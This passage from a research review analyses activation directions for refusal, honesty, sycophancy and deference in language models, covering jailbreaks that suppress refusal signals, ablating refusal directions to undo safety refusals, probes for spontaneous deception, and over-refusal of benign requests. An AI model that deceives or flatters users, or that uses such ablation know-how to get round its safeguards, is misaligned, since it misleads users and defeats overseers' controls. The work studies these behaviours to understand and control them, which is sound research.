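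Zhao and colleagues found two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so they used another test to distinguish them. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. The model's usual output was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction did not change it.

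The result for the harmfulness direction is the more convincing of the two, because it made the model say "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal. That direction therefore can't simply be making refusal words more likely. The unchanged "No" under the refusal direction is ambiguous, because a direction that promotes negative words would produce it whether or not the model represented the question about cakes as harmful. When the question was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No", which suggests that the direction does promote negative words. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection, that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. In their reply in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly.

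Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, can move the two signals separately. *HARC* (2026) found that one well-known jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, while another pushed the harmfulness signal below zero and raised the refusal signal. A third suppressed both. The first two patterns would not occur if harmfulness and refusal were a single quantity.

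Harmfulness seems to involve many directions. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that the harmfulness direction can vary with the kind of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo* followed a model through its training and found that different kinds of harm never converged on one direction, although they shared a structured space. However, *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) built a subspace from many kinds of harm and nearly eliminated harmful output by steering along only the subspace's dominant direction, with little loss of usefulness.

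### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, for example because they lack information, can't process a video, or are asked a question that assumes they have a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the directions for two types was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions computed from different prompts of the same type had cosines of about 0.97 or higher, so the differences between types aren't sampling noise.

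The typical cosine is weaker evidence of a shared refusal component than it seems, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the average activations for benign prompts, hate speech and incomplete questions were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the benign average would be 60 degrees apart. Their cosine would be exactly 0.5 even if the two types of refusal had nothing in common. Comparing the refusal directions with a direction from the benign pool to another answerable topic, such as cooking, would show how much similarity the shared starting point creates.

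Interventions provide better evidence. Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the models answered 100 requests that they should refuse and 100 benign ones. All 11 directions increased refusal of both kinds of request. The table gives the range across directions for Gemma.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
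| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

The first row is odd. The researchers chose the benign requests so that the unsteered model would refuse half of them, and a push towards refusal shouldn't lower that proportion. The baseline may come from a different run.

They describe the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal as nearly identical for every direction. At the highest strength, the directions almost inevitably look alike because the model refuses nearly everything. A fairer comparison holds the refusal rate on harmful requests constant. In the settings where Gemma refused 98% of harmful requests, it refused between 65% and 88% of benign ones, so the choice of direction matters somewhat. Still, every setting that reached 98% or more made the model refuse over half of the benign requests.

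The directions differed more in how the model refused. In Gemma, every classified refusal cited the model's own limitations under the direction for questions that treat the model as human, and harm or ethics under the general safety direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the first direction most often produced safety refusals.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. When the researchers removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. However, on a common pool of refused prompts, about 65% of them safety-related, removing the same direction turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers, compared with 14.1% for Llama and 12.5% for Qwen. These low rates are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of safety refusals.

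A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types did far better on that pool, reversing 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Because this is a single direction, the result supports a large component shared across types, although a direction computed from any one type does not reliably find it.

To explain the overlap, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of the 11 types of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features whose firing rate on refused prompts most exceeded their rate on benign prompts. In the middle layer they examined, 893 features were on all 11 lists. The lists shared the same pool of benign prompts, which could inflate this number too, because a feature that happens to be rare in those prompts ranks higher on almost every list.

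Over-refusal seems to be represented differently from ordinary refusal. When the researchers compared benign prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered, the resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless prompts clustered close to refused harmful ones by the end of the prompt. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found partial alignment instead. It also found that more dimensions were needed to account for 80% of the variation among over-refused prompts than among harmful ones, perhaps partly because the over-refused prompts were more varied.

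### Many directions, one response

These results fit together better once the thing that experimenters measure is separated from the things that a model represents. A refusal rate is a single number. Let s(x) be the log-odds that a model refuses, given the activation x. For a small step d,

s(x + d) ≈ s(x) + ∇s·d

where ∇s, the gradient, points in the direction in which s rises fastest. Any direction with a positive dot product with ∇s makes refusal more likely. A direction whose cosine with ∇s is 0.5 needs a step twice as long to have the same effect, and the part of the step perpendicular to ∇s can change the tone or the stated reason instead. This matches what Joad and colleagues saw when they added their directions.

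It also means the one-dimensional response is partly a product of the measurement. For small steps from a given activation, any single number has one direction of fastest increase, however many mechanisms the model uses. Refusal would be one-dimensional in a stronger sense if ∇s pointed the same way for every kind of request and stayed the same over long steps.

The newest evidence suggests that this holds approximately for safety refusals but not for other refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which adding more stops improving control. Control must stop improving on both tests, and a reply counts as a success only if it is coherent. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests. Different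 extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, as expected if many directions overlap with ∇s.

The models also refused when an instruction told them to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion. Removing the safety directions hardly affected these refusals. Five directions computed from general refusals didn't control them reliably either. Removing all five left the refusals largely in place in Llama and made the replies less coherent in Qwen.

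Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal, but part of the contrast may come from their method. They computed the safety directions from prompts alone and the general ones from prompts followed by finished replies. The end of a reply may reveal that the model has refused without containing the signal that made it refuse. A model told to decline everything is also following an instruction, and removing a refusal direction may not stop it from following that instruction. This may also help explain why Llama-2 kept refusing under its system prompt in Arditi and colleagues' experiments.

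### What training changes

The geometry depends on how a model learned to refuse. The repeated first words that concentrate the gradients in the experiments by Labunets also help to shape the refusal direction. A model scores each possible next token k by the dot product of its final activation with an output vector wₖ. If the target token is t, the gradient with respect to that activation is

g = Σ pₖwₖ − wₜ

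where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to token k. Training steps that follow −g push the activation towards wₜ and away from the average of the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt feels the same pull.

In the chemistry experiment by Labunets, versions with more varied openings also refused more often after the removal of one direction. The versions compared had refused at similar rates beforehand, so stronger training alone doesn't explain the difference. But removing several directions at once might still have suppressed the refusals.

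Some of the structure behind refusal exists before alignment training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) computed a refusal direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to a version fine-tuned on example answers. The fine-tuned model then refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did under the same intervention. The direction transferred less well to Meta's released chat model, which had also undergone preference training.

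To compare training methods, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example answers, on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of better and worse answers. In all three models, the refusal directions produced by training on example answers and on pairs resembled each other more than either resembled the direction produced by training with reasoning.

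Training also changed the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Gemma trained on example answers complied with 31.0% of harmful requests and refused 36.0% of benign ones. With reasoning, these rates fell to 7.9% and 0.8%. Training on pairs brought them to 0.0% and 31.6%. Strong steering along any of the directions Joad and colleagues tested made the model refuse more harmful and benign requests, but training can reduce harmful compliance and over-refusal at the same time.

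Training on pairs required a different selection of prompts, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training method. Nguyen and colleagues also counted refusals of benign requests by looking for stock phrases, which could miss some refusals from a model that had learned to give an explanation before refusing.

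## Honesty and deference in activations

A false statement is only a lie if the model represents it as false, so experimenters can't recognise a lie from the text of a reply the way they can recognise a refusal. Much of the research on honesty therefore starts from the activations. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in most tests, but honesty and deference both seem to involve several directions.

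### Training a truth probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To train one, researchers run statements that they know to be true or false through the model. They record the residual stream at one layer and average it over the tokens, so that each statement becomes a single vector x. Logistic regression then finds the direction w and the constant b that make

p(true) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

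as accurate as possible, and w is the truth direction. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: by definition, about the world, by logical inference, within a work of fiction, and about ethical behaviour. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others.

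The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. For the first, the researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted its true statements as lies, because telling the truth broke the instruction.

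Neither failure clearly shows that the probes miss lies. Labelling a true statement a lie is debatable, and a probe for literal truth should fail on data labelled this way. In the sycophancy data, a model told by a mathematician that the answer is A might sincerely revise its estimate, in which case a probe that classifies the new answer as true is working correctly. Asking the model again afterwards in neutral terms, as the MASK benchmark does, would help separate lies from changes of mind.

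A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general truth direction exists even though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues found several such directions by removing the first from the activations, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating this. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, were accurate across all the datasets. After removing the general directions and those that some kinds of truth shared, the researchers still found directions that worked for one kind and performed close to chance on the rest. They conclude that truth directions ranging from general to specific coexist.

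### Comparing two probes

The ordinary cosine between two probes predicted poorly how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A weighted version did far better (R² = 0.98):

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Suppose activations have two coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that their outputs are nearly opposite. But their weighted cosine is 0.998, because the coordinate on which they differ hardly varies.

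The calculation for sloppy models also applies to the probe. Changing the probe's weights by δ changes its score on an activation x by δ·x. For centred activations with covariance Σ, the average squared change is δᵀΣδ, so coordinates with little variance are sloppy directions for the probe. The language model may still respond strongly to changes in those coordinates.

The R² of 0.98 is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. One probe was trained on that kind of data and is almost always right, so the other probe's agreement with it is nearly a measure of accuracy. The result is still a useful warning that a low ordinary cosine doesn't show that two probes detect different things.

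### Detecting and steering

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect behaviour in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that general directions may be mixtures of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for control.

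The evidence for that is thin. A change of 0.05 in log-probability raises the probability of the correct answer by about 5% in relative terms, and it rarely changes which answer the model ranks first. The test also measured factual recall in a setting that did not encourage deception. The sycophancy direction hurt recall even more than the general one did, so the general direction may have done badly because it included sycophancy. A fairer test would apply both kinds of direction on prompts likely to elicit deception.

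Alignment training seems to move sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in activation space. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues propose that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But Huang and Cai found strong deference in a base model with no alignment training, so the shift can't be the whole explanation.

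### Why deceptive answers flip more often

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, studied how stable honest and deceptive answers are. In one of their dilemmas, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth would cost that person a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between correcting the manager and accepting the praise. Models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families preferred honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first, and reasoning made them more honest.

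The researchers then paraphrased the dilemmas, sampled new reasoning, and added random noise to the activations at each step. In all three tests, deceptive answers became honest much more often than honest answers became deceptive. They conclude that deceptive answers occupy narrower regions of the activation space.

Some of this asymmetry follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model answers the same dilemmas twice, and nothing distinguishes the first round from the second. Changes from deceptive to honest must then be as common as changes in the other direction, but far fewer answers were deceptive to begin with. The flip rates therefore satisfy

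P(flip | deceptive) / P(flip | honest) = P(honest) / P(deceptive)

which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 if 80% of answers are honest. Resampling would produce this fourfold difference in any model, whatever the shape of its activation space. The same applies to paraphrases if the original wording is just one paraphrase among many. Noise during reasoning may also act partly as a fresh sample.

Two other tests avoid this problem. In the first, Yuan and colleagues stopped the reasoning after every sentence and asked for an answer, using a sample with equal numbers of changes in each direction. Runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones. In the second, they took pairs of finished reasoning texts that led to the same answer and moved gradually from one final hidden state to the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the probability of that answer stayed above 0.5 along all 192 honest paths but only 161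 of the 192 deceptive ones. In Qwen-3-4B, it stayed above 0.5 along every path. With strong noise added, it did so along 172 honest and 164 deceptive paths, a difference that could be due to chance. Honest answers therefore look more stable in Gemma, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. The dilemmas also test what a model recommends, which may differ from what it would do itself.

### Activation noise and weight stiffness

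Even a clear difference in flip rates wouldn't show that deception is steeper than honesty. Let m be the log-odds of the model's chosen answer over the alternative, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the activations. Small random noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate changes m by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖. The answer flips if this pushes m below zero, so the flip rate depends on

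m / (σ‖g‖)

Deceptive answers could flip more often because the slope ‖g‖ is steeper or because the margin m is smaller, meaning that the decision was closer. If two answers have the same slope, with σ‖g‖ equal to 1, the one with a margin of 0.5 flips 31% of the time and the one with a margin of 3 flips about 0.1% of the time.

Random noise can't measure whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions either. In the formula, the flip rate depends on g only through its length, so one steep direction can give the same flip rate as a thousand gentle ones.

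Adding noise to activations gives even less direct evidence about stiffness in the weights. Noise at a matrix's output tests only the gradient there, while sensitivity to the weights also depends on the matrix's inputs and how those inputs align across prompts. The noise is also redrawn at every step and tends to cancel out, whereas fine-tuning makes a fixed change to the weights that affects every token of every prompt. A model could therefore keep answering honestly under heavy noise but lose its honesty after a small, consistent weight update.

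### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most deception probes are trained on models instructed to deceive, but the deception that worries developers is usually uninstructed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a fact and a scenario. Some also told the model to be honest or deceptive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive.

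Averaged over the tokens of the reply, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for leaving out information, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy. The best probe trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with 89% accuracy, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous deception. Instructed examples were therefore a usable substitute for spontaneous ones in training probes simply to detect deception. But when probes also had to identify the type of deception, those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

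On prompts with only an incentive, steering with the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while steering with the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. The spontaneous direction worked slightly better for omission on the same prompts.

The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. A direction can control deception even if it is taken from a position where a probe can hardly detect it. One plausible reason is that the response isn't yet determined at that point, so steering can still change it even though a probe has little to detect.

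Among prompts where the model had fabricated an answer, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions of the same size. The 35% might reflect the fragility that Yuan and colleagues describe, but some fabrications would probably have disappeared on a second try without any intervention. The sample may also have been small, since the percentages are consistent with only 29 prompts.

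### Agreeing with users

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviours that people often group together. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, the model agrees with a true claim. In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, whatever it says about the claim. They used arithmetic problems such as 18 − 12 and simple facts, and computed a difference-of-averages direction for each behaviour.

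In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and from layer 30 the directions partly realigned. The direction for praise was nearly orthogonal to both, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer.

Steering changed each behaviour fairly selectively. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. Steering was less selective on harder questions about common misconceptions, where the effect on the target behaviour was 4.5 times the side effect for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 times for genuine agreement.

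Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are functionally independent. For praise, the evidence is good. The two kinds of agreement, however, could come from a general agreement signal combined with a general truth signal. Suppose the activations contain two perpendicular features, one equal to a when the reply agrees with the user and −a when it doesn't, and the other equal to t when the reply is true and −t when it is false. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to (a, −t) and the one for genuine agreement to (a, t). Their cosine is

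(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

This is 1 in early layers that represent agreement but not yet truth, and 0 once both features are equally strong. The strengthening of the truth feature is therefore enough to explain a fall from 0.99 to 0.07.

The same two features would also explain the selective steering. Steering along (a, −t) pushes the model towards both agreement and falsehood. Both effects make it more likely to repeat a user's false claim, but they cancel when the claim is true. Comparing the sycophantic direction with a truth direction computed from the same sums, presented without a user, would show whether sycophancy has a component distinct from truth.

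*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) studies a steering direction defined without reference to truth. Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, then stated an opinion and, separately, its opposite. On some topics the model agreed with both, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. The steering direction was the model's average activation before disagreeing minus its average activation before agreeing.

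This direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%, and agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 means identical, but the steering direction lay almost equally in both. This is expected because the contrast was between agreement and disagreement, which corresponds to pushing along only the first feature in the two-feature example.

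Buchan finds it puzzling that sycophantic agreement fell so much further when both kinds of agreement started at similar rates. A difference in log-odds could explain this. In 20 trials, agreement rates of 99% and 99.9999% usually look the same, although their log-odds are 4.6 and 13.8. Lowering both log-odds by 6 would cut the first rate to about 20% but leave the second above 99.9%. Measuring the log-odds directly would test this explanation. The results come from one compressed model, and the same method barely worked on Mistral-7B, where sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%.

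### Trusting sources and obeying instructions

A model can also defer to claimed authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. They removed the activation direction for one kind of endorsement and measured how often the model still gave the wrong answer. The table gives the change in this rate, in percentage points.

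| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answers from a source | Wrong answers from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Reducing deference to users would therefore leave most deference to sources in place. The separation is incomplete in OLMo, where removing the source direction reduced deference to users slightly more than removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, the effect of the source direction couldn't be distinguished from the effect of a direction for the assistant persona. In Gemma-4, the related direction for source authority had no reliable effect.

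The source and user directions had cosines of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both consist mostly of a shared signal that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder determines whose endorsement the model follows. At a cosine of 0.95, removing one direction still leaves 31% of the other's length, which might be enough for the remainder to have this effect. Their method also sets the removed component to zero rather than to its usual value on neutral prompts, so part of the effect could come from pushing the activations to unusual values.

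*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested which instructions models defer to when the system prompt and user message conflict, for example when one asks for JSON (a data format) and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction a model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that used only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions.

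Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13% to 16% across four types of conflict. Steering with the average of four probes, one trained on each type, raised it to 53%, far more than any of the four did alone. That average still failed completely in two of the eight arrangements, including one in which the system prompt required JSON or plain prose. All of these conflicts were over format or wording, so nobody knows whether the direction would matter when a user asks a model to ignore a safety rule.

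Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared obedience to the system prompt with obedience to social authority, such as following a chief executive's instruction over an intern's. The probe directions for the two were nearly at right angles, though ordinary cosines between probes can mislead. Zeng then steered the model with the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of conflict. In a test with conflicting demands about length, the answers became shorter whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following, whoever gives the instruction, but the direction may simply have shortened the answers.

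There is even less evidence on accepting oversight. For "corrigible" behaviour, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the most suitable steering steps for individual examples formed several clusters, so one average direction is a compromise between them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the average of the differences between paired examples represents a behaviour poorly when those differences point in different directions.

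*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses a "correction" direction to steer models towards correcting a false claim in a user's request, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) uses one to steer them towards fixing their own mistakes. Neither tests whether a model lets a person correct it. Nobody seems to have shown that an activation direction controls whether an agent obeys a genuine request to stop, so calling any direction an oversight direction would be premature.

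### Comparing refusal, honesty and deference

Refusal of harmful requests is the most concentrated of the three behaviours in activations. Honesty has several general directions and others specific to one kind of truth, while deference has different directions for users, sources and system prompts. Part of this contrast comes from how broadly researchers define each behaviour. For example, a single direction works well for one narrow kind of truth, and Joad and colleagues found many refusal directions once they included refusals unrelated to harm.

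We can't yet compare the steepness of the directions for refusing, lying and deferring, because experimenters use different layers, step sizes and measures of success, and most take steps large enough to change the reply. A fair comparison would move each model's activations by the same small fraction of their usual length and record the change in the log-odds of each behaviour.

Specificity is hardest to achieve for deference, because deferring is often right. A direction that stops a model from trusting false sources is little use if the model then ignores correct ones too. Kumar and Chopra found no loss on general knowledge or maths after removing their authority direction, but their samples were so small that they could have missed losses of 6 to 14 points. They didn't test whether the models still learned from correct sources. Buchan ran the equivalent test for agreement with users,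 and the direction failed it.

No one appears to have published a Fisher spectrum for honesty, and none of these studies of deference computes one. The closest measurement is for ordinary text. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, computes the Fisher matrix for activations instead of weights:

G = JᵀHJ

Here H is the Fisher matrix at the model's final hidden state, and J describes how that state responds to activations at an earlier layer. Across 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the KL divergence after a small step was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the value predicted from G. In standardised coordinates, the second to eightieth eigenvalues of H were roughly proportional to one over their rank. If the first eigenvalue also followed this pattern, it would account for 20% of the total for those eighty, and the first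 five would account for 46%. The eigenvalues are therefore fairly concentrated for general text too, without a clear gap between stiff and sloppy directions.

To measure stiffness for honesty, one could take the gradient g of the log-odds between an honest and a dishonest answer to each of a set of prompts that tempt a model to lie, then find the eigenvalues of the average of g gᵀ. Computing G on these prompts wouldn't be enough, because G also counts changes in wording. Gradients with respect to activations would give the spectrum for honesty in activations, and gradients with respect to weights would give the spectrum that matters for fine-tuning. The same method would work for deference, using the log-odds between the model's own answer and the user's.

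## What sensitivity means for steering

A steering vector that makes a model refuse more often usually changes other parts of its output too. If the vector is small, the Fisher matrix for activations predicts the size of that change, and researchers can use the matrix to find the vector that reaches a given goal with the least disturbance. That vector tends to avoid stiff directions, so a behaviour can be easy to steer without lying along one.

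### Stiffness in activations

The Fisher matrix at the final activation is the covariance of the output vectors wₖ, with each token weighted by its probability pₖ and w̄ as the weighted average:

H = Σ pₖ(wₖ − w̄)(wₖ − w̄)ᵀ

Picozzi's matrix G = JᵀHJ extends this to earlier layers. A shift δ there moves the final activation by about Jδ, so the output changes by

KL ≈ ½(Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½δᵀGδ

A stiff activation direction is an eigenvector of G with a large eigenvalue. G is specific to one prompt and one position in the text, because H and J depend on the current activations. If the model is certain of the next token, H is zero and no direction is stiff. If only three tokens are possible, H has at most two nonzero eigenvalues.

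The formula is accurate for very small steps. In Picozzi's 99 cases, on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.000. The eigenvalues of H were fairly concentrated. They fell roughly as one over their rank, and on ordinary text the top five accounted for 55% of the total.

G can be more concentrated than H, because J stretches some directions and shrinks others. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured G's effective rank, which equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers per token, the median was 131 near the output and 18 at an early layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers per token, the median was between 3 and 6.

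The figures for the larger models probably overstate the concentration. The calculation kept only 50 directions, and the researchers chose prompts where three tokens held at least 70% of the probability. G tends to be concentrated in any model when so few tokens are likely.

### The least disturbing step

Suppose an experimenter wants to raise some quantity, such as the log-odds of refusing. If q is its gradient with respect to the activations, a small shift δ raises it by q·δ. The shortest step that achieves a gain b points along q, but the shortest step isn't necessarily the one that disturbs the output least. To find that one, minimise ½δᵀGδ while holding q·δ at b. At the minimum, no change that preserves the gain can lower the cost, so the gradient of the cost, Gδ, must be parallel to q. This gives

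δ = b G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

at a cost of b²/(2qᵀG⁻¹q). A step along G⁻¹q follows what statisticians call the natural gradient.

Suppose two activation coordinates have sensitivities of 100 and 1, so that G = diag(100, 1), and both raise the target equally, so that q = (1, 1). A step δ has a quadratic penalty of ½δᵀGδ. For a gain of 1, the plain step along q is (0.5, 0.5), and its penalty is ½(100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25) = 12.6. The corrected step is about (0.01, 0.99), and its penalty is 0.50. These steps are too long for the approximation to be reliable, but for a gain of 0.1 both penalties are a hundred times smaller and their ratio is still 25.5.

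If the first coordinate is measured in units a tenth as large, G becomes the identity matrix. The plain step in the new units is the same as the corrected step in the old ones. The plain step therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, while the corrected step doesn't.

Picozzi proves that the cost ratio can't exceed (M + m)²/(4Mm), where M and m are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The example reaches this limit because q gives both directions equal weight. If q lay along a single eigenvector, the plain step would already be the best one.

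In a real model, some eigenvalues of G are so close to zero that using G⁻¹ would produce enormous steps. Both studies therefore use (G + αI)⁻¹q, where α is a small positive number. The result can still depend heavily on numerical precision. When Picozzi repeated the calculation in a 16-bit number format, the cosine similarity between the 16-bit and 32-bit results was only 0.06 to 0.54.

### Easy to steer, or stiff?

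In the example, 99% of the corrected step's gain comes from the flat coordinate. The stiff coordinate affects the target just as much, but using it disturbs everything else. Good steering therefore avoids directions that are stiff for the rest of the output.

Stiffness describes how strongly a model responds to a short step, whereas a behaviour is steerable if a step of any length changes it without changing much else. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a direction is stiff unless the experimenter also reports the length of the step. Suppose a one-unit step raises the log-odds of refusal by 5 in one model and by 0.1 in another. A one-unit step in the first model and a 50-unit step in the second would each raise the refusal rate from 8% to 92%. But the log-odds of refusal rise 50 times faster per unit in the first model, and the corresponding Fisher eigenvalue is 2,500 times larger.

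Failure to steer is just as ambiguous, because even if a behaviour is very sensitive to a direction, steering along it may ruin the model's grammar before the behaviour changes noticeably.

A single number can express the difference. If the next token decides whether the model refuses, and it refuses with probability p, then a small step changes the yes-or-no outcome by ½p(1 − p)(q·δ)². The whole output must change by at least this much. The share of the change that concerns refusal is therefore

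s = p(1 − p)(q·δ)² / δᵀGδ

which lies between 0 and 1. In the two-coordinate example with p = 0.5, the share is 1% for the plain step and 25% for the corrected one. This is the activation version of the ratio between safety sensitivity and general sensitivity in the weights, with both measured on the same prompt.

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is clearly steerable. They selected it partly because it had little effect on the model's output for harmless prompts, which would favour directions that are fairly flat for ordinary text. One could test whether it is stiff on harmful prompts by scaling it to length 1, computing r̂ᵀGr̂, and comparing the result with the average eigenvalue of G. A value far above the average would mean that refusal lies along a stiff direction in the activations, though not necessarily in the weights.

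Flat directions also help explain why so many different vectors control the same behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two vectors have the same first-order effect if J maps their difference to zero. Vectors that differ by a nearly flat direction have almost the same effect. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the two-coordinate example, with a sensitivity of 0.0001 and no effect on the target. Adding 10 to the corrected step's third coordinate makes the step about ten times longer and nearly perpendicular to the original, but the gain stays the same and the cost rises by only 1%.

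### Tests on language models

Before applying the corrected step, Picozzi predicted how much it would reduce disturbance. Across 11 models, three goals and three depths, the measured reduction was typically 97% of the predicted one. It was about twelvefold a quarter of the way through the network and sevenfold at three quarters.

In the closest test of a safety behaviour, Picozzi steered two small Qwen chat models to prefer an honest continuation to a flattering one. For the same average gain, the plain gradient step changed the rest of the output 8 to 74 times as much as the corrected step. The difference was 30 to 190 times when the goal was to prefer true statements about capital cities to false ones. However, a 20-question multiple-choice test showed no difference between the methods, so the extra disturbance may not have mattered much in practice.

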